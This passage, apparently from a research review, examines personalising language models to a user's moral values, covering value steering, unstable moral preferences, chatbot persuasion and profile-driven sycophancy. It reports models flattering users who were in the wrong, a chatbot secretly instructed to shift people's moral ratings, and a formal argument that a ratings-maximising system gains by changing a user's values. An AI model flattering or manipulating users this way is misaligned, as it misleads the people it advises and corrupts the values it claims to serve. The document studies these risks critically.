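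In one scenario, the user has won a six-month funded residency to produce a series on street vendors, but she coordinates medication deliveries for three elderly neighbours and gives her sister's newborn twins their late bottle. Without personalisation, the model advised her to stay. When her value profile put achievement and independence first, the model advised her to go under every method that used the profile. Personalisation can therefore reverse the advice, and here that would also affect her neighbours.

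### How close the match was

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then compared the order of the values in the answer with their order in the user's profile, counting only the values relevant to the scenario. They used Spearman's rank correlation. If there are n values without ties, and d is the difference between a value's two ranks, then

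ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical orders score 1, unrelated orders score about 0, and reversed orders score −1. Carla ranks her four relevant values in the order dependability, caring, interpersonal conformity, rule conformity. An answer that moved interpersonal conformity from third place to first and left the others in order would score 0.4.

| What the model had | Rank correlation | Logic score out of 5 |
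|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and trained weights | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Information about the user's values clearly helped, and the best method's correlation was about four times that of an unpersonalised model. The match was still loose, but a correlation of 1 isn't a realistic target. The rater makes mistakes, and the model had to take a side in two to four sentences, which is little room to express a whole ranking.

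Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute much of the improvement to selecting the values that matter for each question, since the short prompt beat the full profile. But when they removed the line about values to play down, the short prompt's score fell from 0.363 to 0.295 on a smaller set of answers, about level with the full profile. Selecting two values apparently helped little unless the prompt also named the values to play down. This makes sense for a dilemma, where nearly everybody cares about both sides to some extent.

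The trained weights may also matter less than they appear to in the table. On Qwen3-8B, the prompt alone scored 0.541, and adding trained weights raised the score only to 0.593. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive Google model, the prompt scored 0.354, compared with 0.064 without personalisation. The general pattern held on all three models, but none is close to the strongest systems available in late 2026.

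A more basic limit is that the correlation measures which values an answer expresses. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they were not trying to predict what users would decide. Ana, Ben and Carla could have identical profiles because they share a rule about reporting fraud and disagree only about this case. A model could score perfectly on this test by capturing their priorities, yet lack fit because it gives two of them advice they reject.

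### Whether readers notice the difference

The main scores come from an AI rater and are somewhat circular. GPT-4o wrote the longer answers used to train the add-ons to express each value, and a smaller model from the same family then judged whether the results expressed it. The add-ons may partly have learned to express values in ways that GPT models recognise. The rater was instructed to ignore the mere mention of a value's name, which removes the crudest version of this problem.

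Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked the rater against people. They had 51 participants read ten answers each and rate how much each answer emphasised particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6 where 4 meant "some" emphasis and 5 meant "strong" emphasis. Half of the answers came from the unpersonalised model and half from the version with selected values in the prompt. The average rating for the targeted values rose from 4.44 to 4.62 (a difference of 0.19 before rounding), so both averages lay between "some" and "strong". Ratings of other values hardly changed, so the steering affected the right values, but only slightly.

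A small increase in emphasis on a value can greatly increase rank correlation. If an answer expresses several values about equally, emphasizing one slightly more can move it from third place to first. Most readers could therefore find the advice hard to distinguish from ordinary advice, even with a correlation of 0.372.

The correlation of 0.522 has less support because no human readers rated the values in those answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh left the version with trained weights out of the human ratings of values so that changes in style would not influence them. People did rate that version's reasoning, giving it an average of 3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.41 from the AI judge. The AI rater of values agreed moderately with human readers, with a correlation of 0.48. That is respectable for a task on which people often disagree, but it leaves plenty of room for error.

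Poole and Jahanbakhsh deliberately didn't ask participants whether the advice suited them, because people might confuse advice that reflects their values with advice they like for other reasons. That concern is fair, but the omission matters because AI judges can be too generous about personalisation. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) collected 550 conversations from real people and had people judge each stage of the process. According to Language Interaction Lab's summary of the work, *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026), people rated the personalised answers no better than generic ones, while AI judges rated them highly. The models also treated two to three times too many facts about the user as relevant. Those facts were mostly details such as jobs, hobbies and preferred formats, so the result doesn't transfer directly to values, but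 it is a good reason to want more human ratings.

### Users who care most about power or success

The match also varied across users. For people whose top value was preserving nature, the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.61 under the best method. It rose from −0.04 to 0.41 for those who put dominance first, and from 0.11 to 0.43 for those who put achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that ordinary training has made the model cautious and considerate, and therefore less able to express self-interested priorities.

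The dominance group gained more from steering than the nature group did (0.45 against 0.37), but it finished lower because the unpersonalised model started so far from its values. The achievement group also started low, and it gained less, so "harder to steer" describes it better than it describes the dominance group.

The AI judge of logic may have had similar leanings. Under activation steering with selected values, the average score it gave fell to 2.78 when both values were personal ones, such as achievement or pleasure. It was told not to reward answers for being kind or conventional. But it also scored such answers lower when only the prompt had changed, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh think it was probably penalising the values themselves. If they are right, a developer who used this judge to filter out poor reasoning would also filter out some users' priorities. A model that is slow to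 encourage a taste for dominance would be less faithful to users who value dominance, though many people might welcome it.

### Demographics and a person's other opinions

Adding a user's age, gender, party and ethnicity raised the correlation by only 0.002. It also helped little on Gemini, and on Qwen the score fell slightly. These facts do correlate with values across a population, but knowing only that Carla is a 45-year-old Democrat gives a model little basis for predicting whether she puts loyalty above rules.

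Earlier work makes demographics look more useful. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) used the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 70 countries about topics including religion, politics, trust and ethics. They turned 93,279 people's answers into plain statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". They then gave a model some of one person's statements and asked it to pick that person's answers to 39 other questions, repeating this for 800 people with three sets of questions.

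| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, knowing nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 of the person's statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |

Demographic facts helped about as much here as 50 statements of opinion. But Jiang and colleagues used answers to 31 demographic questions from a worldwide sample, and such answers may reveal a lot about the kind of society a person comes from. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had four facts about each person, and their sample came from a single country. Once GPT-4o had a person's statements, adding demographic facts did not significantly improve its accuracy.

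GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was given 200 statements a person had made about their values, but predicted those values slightly less accurately than a method that gave everybody the most common answer. The statements did contain useful information, because a simple search for respondents with similar answers reached 73.7 per cent accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B also reached about 73 per cent after training on other people's survey answers. A newer model might do better without such training, but the best predictions of one person's values in this study depended on records of thousands of other people.

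Only some of the questions concerned morality, and GPT-4o did comparatively well on those. On ethical values and norms, 200 statements raised its accuracy from 65.5 to 77.8 per cent, while on economic values it stayed at about 58 per cent. Perhaps moral opinions are more strongly correlated, so that someone who condemns one practice probably condemns several others. But choosing between fixed answers about a general norm is easier than judging a particular case. Carla could say in a survey that cheating is never justifiable and still not consider a padded receipt cheating.

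### Moral judgments and matters of taste

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and language models' judgements of particular cases. It used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, along with 51,776 verdicts from commenters and their reasons. The researchers asked models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as commenters had given, then compared the shares that found the behaviour acceptable. The best single models differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. The gap was small when commenters mostly agreed and largest when they were split, reaching about 34 points for GPT models.

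The models and the commenters also gave different reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted these into 60 moral values, and the ten most common made up 81.6 per cent of the models' mentions but 35.2 per cent of the commenters'. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions, about four times its share of the commenters'. Someone whose moral reasons lie outside this narrow set will rarely see them in a model's ordinary answers, which suggests that a personal profile would have to change those answers a lot.

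Demographic stand-ins failed here as well. Russo and colleagues had models answer as commenters of a certain age and gender, and in another version they added political leanings inferred from the forums where people posted. Both versions did slightly worse than the plain GPT models. Another method samples from the values that people tend to invoke on a topic, such as family or work, and has the model reason from them. Russo and colleagues report that this improved alignment with human judgments by 64.3 per cent. The result is strong evidence that explicit values can steer moral verdicts, but the method was meant to match the spread of opinion in a crowd. Values drawn at random from what commenters say about work could reproduce the split over expense fraud without identifying which side Carla is on.

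Most research on fitting models to individuals studies general preferences between responses, which mix moral views with tastes in length, tone and detail. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a system that assumes people's preferences combine a few shared components in different proportions, so it can estimate a new user's proportions from only a few answers. With fewer than ten answers from a user, it was 10 to 15 per cent better than a single reward model for everybody at scoring preferred responses above rejected ones. A separate reward model for each user did poorly because it could not learn from other people's answers.

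*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a useful check on results like these, which is to predict a user's choices once with scores fitted to that user and once with scores fitted to another user chosen at random. If the personal scores do no better, the system has learned nothing distinctive about that person. Even a system that predicts a user's choices well may not give that user good advice. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) reports that the usual measures of a personal reward model don't predict how a system behaves once it uses that model to write answers.

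None of this work shows that Carla's corrections would produce the profile that Poole and Jahanbakhsh got from a questionnaire. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the qualities people said they wanted in AI answers with the answers they rated highly. People's stated priorities matched their ratings fairly well on the relative importance of broad qualities, but revealed little about how much weight they gave to length. When people rated answers on one quality, their ratings could also reward something else, such as a longer answer. Estimating separate weights for each person improved predictions of how high their ratings would be, but not of which answers they would rank above others. The ranking matters more for advice about the colleague, because the system has to predict which of two answers Carla would choose, and knowing that she tends to give low ratings helps little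 with that.

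## Do a person's corrections express values that person would stand by?

Even if a system could predict which of two answers Carla would choose today, it might have learned something she would disown next week. She may be tired or annoyed with the colleague when she corrects it, or thinking about expense fraud for the first time. People who want an AI to follow their values presumably mean the values they would still endorse after reflection and with the relevant facts, but a correction records an immediate reaction. The best evidence on how much these differ comes from studies that gave the same people the same moral choice more than once.

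### The same choice on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make them harder to recognise. The studies recruited 30 and 82 people, and the results cover the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions.

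Individuals departed from their own usual answer about 1 per cent of the time on pairs where nearly everybody agreed, and about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average on pairs that divided the participants. In the larger study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer on at least one repeated pair.

Carelessness doesn't explain these changes well. In the larger study, participants could confirm each choice or go back, and they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. They also took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair). Changes were most common when a person's other answers implied that they valued the two patients almost equally. This is a problem for any system that learns from choices, because close calls reveal the most about where someone draws the line but are also the least reliable. Some participants may have been indifferent,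 in which case choosing one patient on Monday and the other on Thursday isn't inconsistent. But as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the patients would not be indifferent, and neither would Carla's colleague.

They also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs. Two models of the same person agreed 79.6 per cent of the time. Some disagreement is inevitable with so few answers per session. Even models of an imaginary participant who always followed fixed rules agreed only 88.6 per cent of the time. The nine-point difference probably arose because real participants were less consistent. Models of different people agreed 73.4 per cent of the time, so participants' answers were apparently only slightly closer to their own earlier answers than to other people's. That comparison is slightly unfair, though, because the models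 of different people used all of each person's sessions and were therefore less noisy.

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about choices of this kind, including two pairs on which many people in the earlier research had changed their answers. Four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered at all while explaining their answers. Two of them changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that working hours shouldn't count, then began using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Six people were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted to know more about the patients. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it shows that explaining a moral choice can change it. A system that learned only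 from the start of one of those four interviews would have learned a view that the person had dropped by the end.

A third study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), repeated the kidney choices on a larger scale. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, and 132 completed all five. They changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and least often when almost every feature favoured the same patient. Models fitted to sessions further apart in time agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

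People with less stable answers were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of the models fitted to each session. When a neural network was trained on one person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people in the less stable half on both measures than for people in the more stable half on both. With a single model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was only 5 points, but that model was worse for every group. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because if someone departs from their usual answer 15 per cent of the time, even a model that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong 15 per cent of the time. But for the least stable group, errors generally also increased with the time since training, which suggests that some people's views were changing over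 time as well as fluctuating.

In all three studies, members of the public with nothing at stake considered hypothetical patients. Carla knows her colleague and will have to live with her decision, which might make her view steadier or more dependent on her temper. People also tend to correct an AI when its answer seems plainly wrong to them, so real corrections may include fewer close calls than these surveys did.

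### Noise, learning and a real change of mind

Suppose Carla has corrected her model ten times for advising her to report petty fraud. The model now advises her to let a colleague's padded receipt go, and she replies that he should be reported. She may have quarrelled with him that morning. She may never have thought the question through and still be working out her view. She may have decided that small dishonesties matter after all. Or she may have discovered hundreds of padded receipts, in which case her values haven't changed and the model should update only its information about the case.

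A system could respond by averaging all her corrections, by trusting the latest one or by asking her to reflect.

| Why Carla reversed her view | Average all corrections | Trust the latest | Ask her to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is angry with this colleague | Keeps her usual view | Adopts a passing mood | She may withdraw the correction |
| She is still working out what she thinks | Keeps ten hasty answers | Adopts a view that may change again | She may reach a settled view |
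| She now thinks small dishonesties matter | Needs ten more such corrections before the new view is in the majority | Adopts the new view at once | She can confirm it and say why |

The kidney results allow a rough comparison of the first two policies. If Carla's view is steady but she gives an unusual answer 14 per cent of the time, a system that follows her latest correction will be wrong about her view 14 per cent of the time. One that follows the majority of her last five corrections will be wrong about 2 per cent of the time, provided her lapses are independent of each other. The majority is more accurate as long as she doesn't change her mind, but it is slower to reflect a change when she does.

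A better system would also account for how close the call was. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that Carla's view of such cases has changed since she last gave it. If this is a close call, on which people give their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, one reversal raises that chance to 24 per cent, a second in a row to 67 per cent and a third to 92 per cent. On a clear case, where people give their usual answer 99 per cent of the time, a single reversal raises it to 84 per cent.

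These calculations can distinguish a lapse from a lasting change, but not a good reason for changing from a bad one. Over the sessions, the more stable participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* came to rely on fewer features of the patients. They might have been tired and taking shortcuts, or they might have worked out what they cared about. A system should give more weight to their early answers in the first case and their late answers in the second. Keswani and colleagues note that existing training methods can give recent choices more weight or make a model less sensitive to noisy ones, but someone has to know which problem they are dealing with to choose between these methods. They conclude that systems need people's reasons as well as their choices.

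That favours asking Carla. Comparing her new judgment with her ten old ones would resemble reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgments about cases until the two fit. But few users want to be questioned after every correction, and people can invent a reason when asked for one. It would make sense to ask only when the answer would change advice on something that matters, as it would here.

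### The anchoring problem

Some people want their values to change, or want to live up to values they don't yet follow. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) imagines a personal adviser that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, then gives the advice most likely to narrow the gap between them. A lapsed vegetarian who hopes to give up meat again might ask whether to eat the meat dish a generous host has offered her. The adviser reminds her of this hope, and she replies that she doesn't recognise herself in that description.

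The adviser can "drop anchor" and keep to the values the person started with, which risks holding her to an ambition she has outgrown. Or it can "chase the horizon" and accept whatever she now says, which risks endorsing every excuse she makes. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between them the anchoring problem.

Lang sees three possible explanations for her reply. The adviser may have been wrong about her values from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may still hold the value and be disowning it because the food smells good. "I never believed that" suggests the first explanation and "I no longer believe that" the second, but someone making excuses could say either. Lang admits that the hardest cases seem almost impossible to tell apart in conversation. In one example, a utilitarian is advised to do something very demanding and decides that utilitarianism is too demanding.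 He may be making excuses, or he may have discovered that he was never a strict utilitarian.

Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user question each other and both have to give reasons. The adviser normally supports the values the user has endorsed after deliberation, but she can persuade it that those values have changed. It asks for more explanation when a change is large and sudden than when it is small and easy to understand. If the change remains unclear, the adviser keeps its existing picture of her for the time being. It could ask Carla whether anything had happened between her and this colleague, and what made this receipt different from the other ten. She would only have to show that she has come to believe reporting him is right, not that it is right.

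This is better than either fixed policy, but it still favours the old view. People who can explain themselves well will get their changes accepted sooner than equally sincere people who can't. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. An adviser that backed Huck's considered view would have told him to turn Jim in. Lang doesn't let the considered view win automatically, because a value someone hasn't yet endorsed may be the one they are growing into. His argument is philosophical, though, and he reports no trial of such an adviser with real users.

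### Acting on advice without reasons of one's own

An AI adviser may have a person's values exactly right and still leave her unable to say why she should follow its advice. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) gives the example of Flora, who is considering giving up meat and whose grandmother has lovingly cooked her a chicken. Suppose eating it is the best choice by Flora's own values, and her AI assistant tells her to. If she eats it only because the assistant recommended it, she may not realize that accepting the meal shows appreciation for her grandmother's effort. Some philosophers hold that an act is fully moral only if the person understands why it is right. Following the advice without that understanding also leaves Flora no better at handling the next family dinner.

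O'Neill and colleagues doubted that machine-learning systems could explain their recommendations in terms people would understand. Today's chatbots give reasons fluently, which answers part of that worry. If an assistant mentions the grandmother's feelings and Flora sees that they matter, she has a reason of her own and no longer needs to trust the assistant. But this depends on her considering the reason, and a busy user may skip to the recommendation.

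A person who accepts advice without examining it also misleads a system that learns from that acceptance. In the earlier Bayesian example, the system learned the most about Carla when she accepted advice to report a dangerous fraud. If she had accepted it only because the AI gave it, most of what the system inferred would be unjustified, because it would be treating its own recommendation as evidence of her values.

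### An experiment on changing moral ratings

Chatbots can also change what people think. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Hong Kong, reports an experiment with 53 people whose average age was about 23. They rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral, non-moral conversation. Participants spoke and the chatbots replied in text. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above five, and for strictness if they had rated it below five. Participants rated the scenarios again straight afterwards, and 47 did so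 once more after 14 to 16 days.

| | Before | Straight after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved by about half a point towards leniency and by more than a point towards strictness, and they hadn't moved back two weeks later. Teng and colleagues say the effect strengthened, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. Views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently.

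The design is weak because the persuasive chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way when people answer a second time, with or without an argument. The neutral scenarios are a poor check on this because they started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled the problem out, but a cleaner test would assign the direction of persuasion at random. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This is weak evidence, since people can notice an argument and still like whoever makes it.

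"Moral values" may be too grand a term for ratings of a few scenarios that participants had just discussed. The change lasted, but that doesn't show it was a bad one. Someone convinced by a good argument about nepotism should still be convinced two weeks later, and someone convinced by a bad argument might be too. A system that waited to see whether Carla's new view lasted would filter out her moods, but it could still mistake the result of successful persuasion for a considered value.

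### When a system influences the values it learns

The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment was instructed to persuade and learned nothing from its users. A personalised model might both learn from its users and persuade them to some extent, even if nobody asked it to persuade. Its advice could shift Carla's views a little, and her next corrections would then reflect the shifted views. Its description of her could also change her views. Lang warns that people who think an AI knows them better than they know themselves may accept what it tells them about their values and then act accordingly. If Carla read in her profile that she does not report colleagues, she might become less likely to report one.

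A toy calculation shows why this would be hard to detect. Let u be how serious Carla considers padded receipts on a nine-point scale, and m the rating implied by the model's advice. She starts at 3 and the model at 7. After each conversation the model moves 30 per cent of the way towards her, and she moves 10 per cent of the way towards it:

u → u + 0.1(m − u)

m → m + 0.3(u − m)

The gap shrinks by 40 per cent with each conversation, and after ten it has almost disappeared, with Carla and the model both at about 4. The system has succeeded by any measure of fit, but a quarter of the original disagreement disappeared because Carla moved towards the view the developer had given the model at the start. If she hadn't moved, the model would have settled at 3, where she started. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for ordinary use.

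Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state the problem formally. The usual mathematical description of a system that makes a series of decisions is a Markov decision process, ⟨S, A, T, R⟩. S is the set of possible states of the world and A the set of actions. T gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and R is the reward for each such step. There is only one R, so the person's values are assumed to be fixed. Carroll and colleagues replace this with

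⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩,

where Θ is the set of values the person might hold and θ is the set they hold at the moment. The same event can now earn different rewards under different values, and the system's actions can affect which values the person comes to hold.

Once θ can change, "serve Carla's values" no longer has a single meaning. Suppose a system will have ten conversations with her. If it fits its advice to her present values, she rates each conversation at 6 points. If it instead uses the first conversation to change her mind, she rates that one at only 2, but rates each of the other nine at 9 because she now likes the advice the system already tended to give. The ratings she gives at the time total 60 points if the system respects her values and 83 if it changes them. But if her original values would rate each of the later conversations at only 3, the second plan totals 29 points by those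 values. A system trained to maximise ratings would therefore have an incentive to change her mind, although no one intended that and she would have objected beforehand.

The incentive depends partly on how far ahead the system plans. In this example, changing Carla's mind brings a benefit only from the third conversation, so a system that optimized each conversation separately would have no incentive to change her values. Carroll and colleagues consider limiting the planning horizon as one way to avoid unwanted influence. That would remove the reward for deliberate manipulation, but it wouldn't stop the drift in the toy calculation, which involved no planning.

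Carroll and colleagues also compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. Each either risked causing undesirable influence or was too cautious to be of much use. Extreme caution has a drawback in Carla's case. A system that must never influence her values could not ask her to reflect on them, since being asked for reasons was enough to change some people's minds in the kidney interviews.

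## Does fitting a model to one user make it flatter that user?

A system that learns from Carla's approval can earn it by giving her good advice, but also by telling her she is right. Her rating doesn't record which of these pleased her. Suppose her approval of an answer is

approval = q + b × a,

where q is how good the advice is by her own considered values, a is 1 if the answer agrees with what she thinks at the moment and 0 if it doesn't, and b is how much she enjoys agreement. Let "report" be the better advice by 0.5, perhaps because the fraud is bigger than she wants to admit, and let b be 1. A model with no idea where she stands expects the same bonus for agreement from either answer, so it does best by giving the better advice. If a stored profile makes it 90 per cent sure that she is against reporting, the expected bonus is 0.9 for "do not report" and 0.1 for "report". That difference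 of 0.8 outweighs the 0.5, and the worse advice now earns more approval.

The numbers are invented, but they show how a profile could encourage sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering a user when a good answer would not. A model can also flatter without a profile, since people often reveal their opinions in their questions.

Some kinds of agreement are more worrying than others. If Carla wrongly says that company rules let staff round up their receipts, a model that agrees misinforms her. If she asks whether she was wrong to shout at her colleague and it replies that anyone would have shouted, it takes her side in a moral conflict. If it replies that the row sounds upsetting, it offers emotional support without implying who was right. The moral conflict is the hard case for personalised alignment because the model is supposed to judge by Carla's values, so agreeing with her could be either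 faithful to them or flattering.

### How much models flatter without a profile

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In every post chosen, the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. The researchers also tested the models on 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as deceiving someone. When the models took a side, they endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

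The standard for the first result is the judgment of a crowd of Reddit users, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human judgments probably reflect American norms. Someone with different values could reject the crowd's verdict without deceiving herself. Some of the 51 per cent may therefore be advice that its recipient would accept on reflection, and the test doesn't measure how much.

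A common explanation for this agreement is that people reward it when they choose between answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested this at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), using three datasets of human choices. A language model graded how much each answer validated the user. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers played the user, the share of choices favoring the more validating answer was 10.6 percentage points higher than the share favoring the less validating one. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. In all three, the two answers were most often equally validating, and much of the preference was for agreement with true claims.

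People's general preference for flattery therefore looks weaker than the explanation assumes. But on moral claims that the grader labelled invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This is the most worrying result for personalisation, because Chatbot Arena's voters are the closest of the three groups to users correcting their own models. However, the result depends on which moral claims a language model labelled invalid.

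AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy, and the criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". They trained a small Llama model on criteria for 20 such values, and it agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained on criteria for the opposite values. The researchers chose these 20 values because they seemed likely to produce this effect, and 20 values chosen at random produced differences in both directions.

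### What a profile adds

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from 38 students at American colleges, who took their ordinary questions to a study chatbot for about two weeks and asked 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten everyday conflicts, each ending with the user asking whether they had been wrong. The conflicts were adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile condensed from those conversations. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

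| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Estimated change with conversations | Estimated change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

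The profile made two of the models much more agreeable, but probably not by showing them what each student wanted to hear. It came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information. For the two models they checked, the increase was not significantly related to how well the model captured the student's personality. Three of the five models also became more agreeable after machine-generated conversations that contained nothing about the user. Personalisation may simply have been a cue for these models to be nice.

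The results of a second test fit the toy calculation better. Students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely the model's short explanations of government policies reflected their own political views. Giving the model a student's conversations did not by itself change the ratings significantly. But when the conversations had given the model a very accurate picture of the student's politics, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it had no picture of them.

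Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each containing a claim and written to draw agreement from one particular person. They counted an answer as inappropriate agreement only if the claim deserved a challenge and the model didn't give one. Putting a one-paragraph description of that person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A description of somebody else changed the rate little, and a long conversation about maths and science lowered it by 1.5 points.

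This is better evidence that the information about the user matters, and not just the extra text. However, the description may have made some claims more believable, since the researchers wrote each message for the person described. The average also combines moral claims with claims about facts, the user's abilities and work, and the nature of AI, so it doesn't measure the effect on moral advice alone. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately most often with users who sounded unwilling to hear disagreement. They did so for 34 per cent of these users' messages, compared with 14 per cent for users who seemed very open to disagreement.

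*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy about facts separately from sycophancy in moral conflicts. It uses profiles of 20 users, built from long, machine-generated dialogues. Of its 1,700 test questions, 100 tested whether the model would go along with a factual error, and 100 tested whether it would take the user's side in a moral or social dilemma regardless of the circumstances. Scores ranged from 0 for complete sycophancy to 100 for complete resistance. Without any memory of the user, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 on facts and 83 on dilemmas. With each of four memory systems, it scored between 38 and 44 on facts and between 43 and 51 on dilemmas. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88 on dilemmas without memory and between 56 and 67 with it.

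These falls are steep, but the researchers wrote the questions to elicit such answers, so the falls are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would get them. The overall drop that Hu and colleagues report, 26 to 61 per cent, also covers irrelevant and repetitive references to the user, which are annoying but aren't flattery. Part of the cause seems to be that memory systems retrieve something even when nothing relevant is stored. The models then gave these memories more than twice as much weight, adjusted for length, as the question.

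### Warmer answers that assign the same blame

The best evidence on the other side is Kelley and Riedl's *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026). They tested nine models on 250 moral disputes from the same Reddit forum and 250 open questions asking for personal advice. Each model answered every prompt twice, once without any user information and once with a short description of an invented user that gave details such as age, job, education and personality. GPT-4o-mini then compared the two answers. The table shows how often it rated the personalised answer higher on each quality. A figure of 50 per cent means personalisation made no difference.

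| Quality compared | Moral disputes | Open advice |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 63.8% | 65.8% |
| Hedging and deference | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing of the problem | 50.9% | 26.8% |
| Attribution of responsibility | 50.3% | Not compared |

Personalised answers were gentler and vaguer, but there was no systematic shift in whom they blamed, and no significant shift in any of the nine models. On open questions, personalised answers challenged the user's framing more often than ordinary ones did. Kelley and Riedl think the description of the user gave the models a basis for diagnosing that person, for example by suggesting that someone very anxious may be misreading the situation.

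The two studies gave the models different information, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Jain and colleagues'. Kelley and Riedl drew each user's traits at random, so the description of the user didn't reveal what that user thought about the dispute. They also rewrote the disputes in neutral language and didn't instruct the models to use the description. By the reasoning of the toy calculation, a description that doesn't reveal the user's opinion shouldn't change the model's verdict. Their result is good evidence that giving a model personal details about a user doesn't have to bias it in her favour. It is weaker evidence about Carla's model, which would have a lot of information about her moral opinions.

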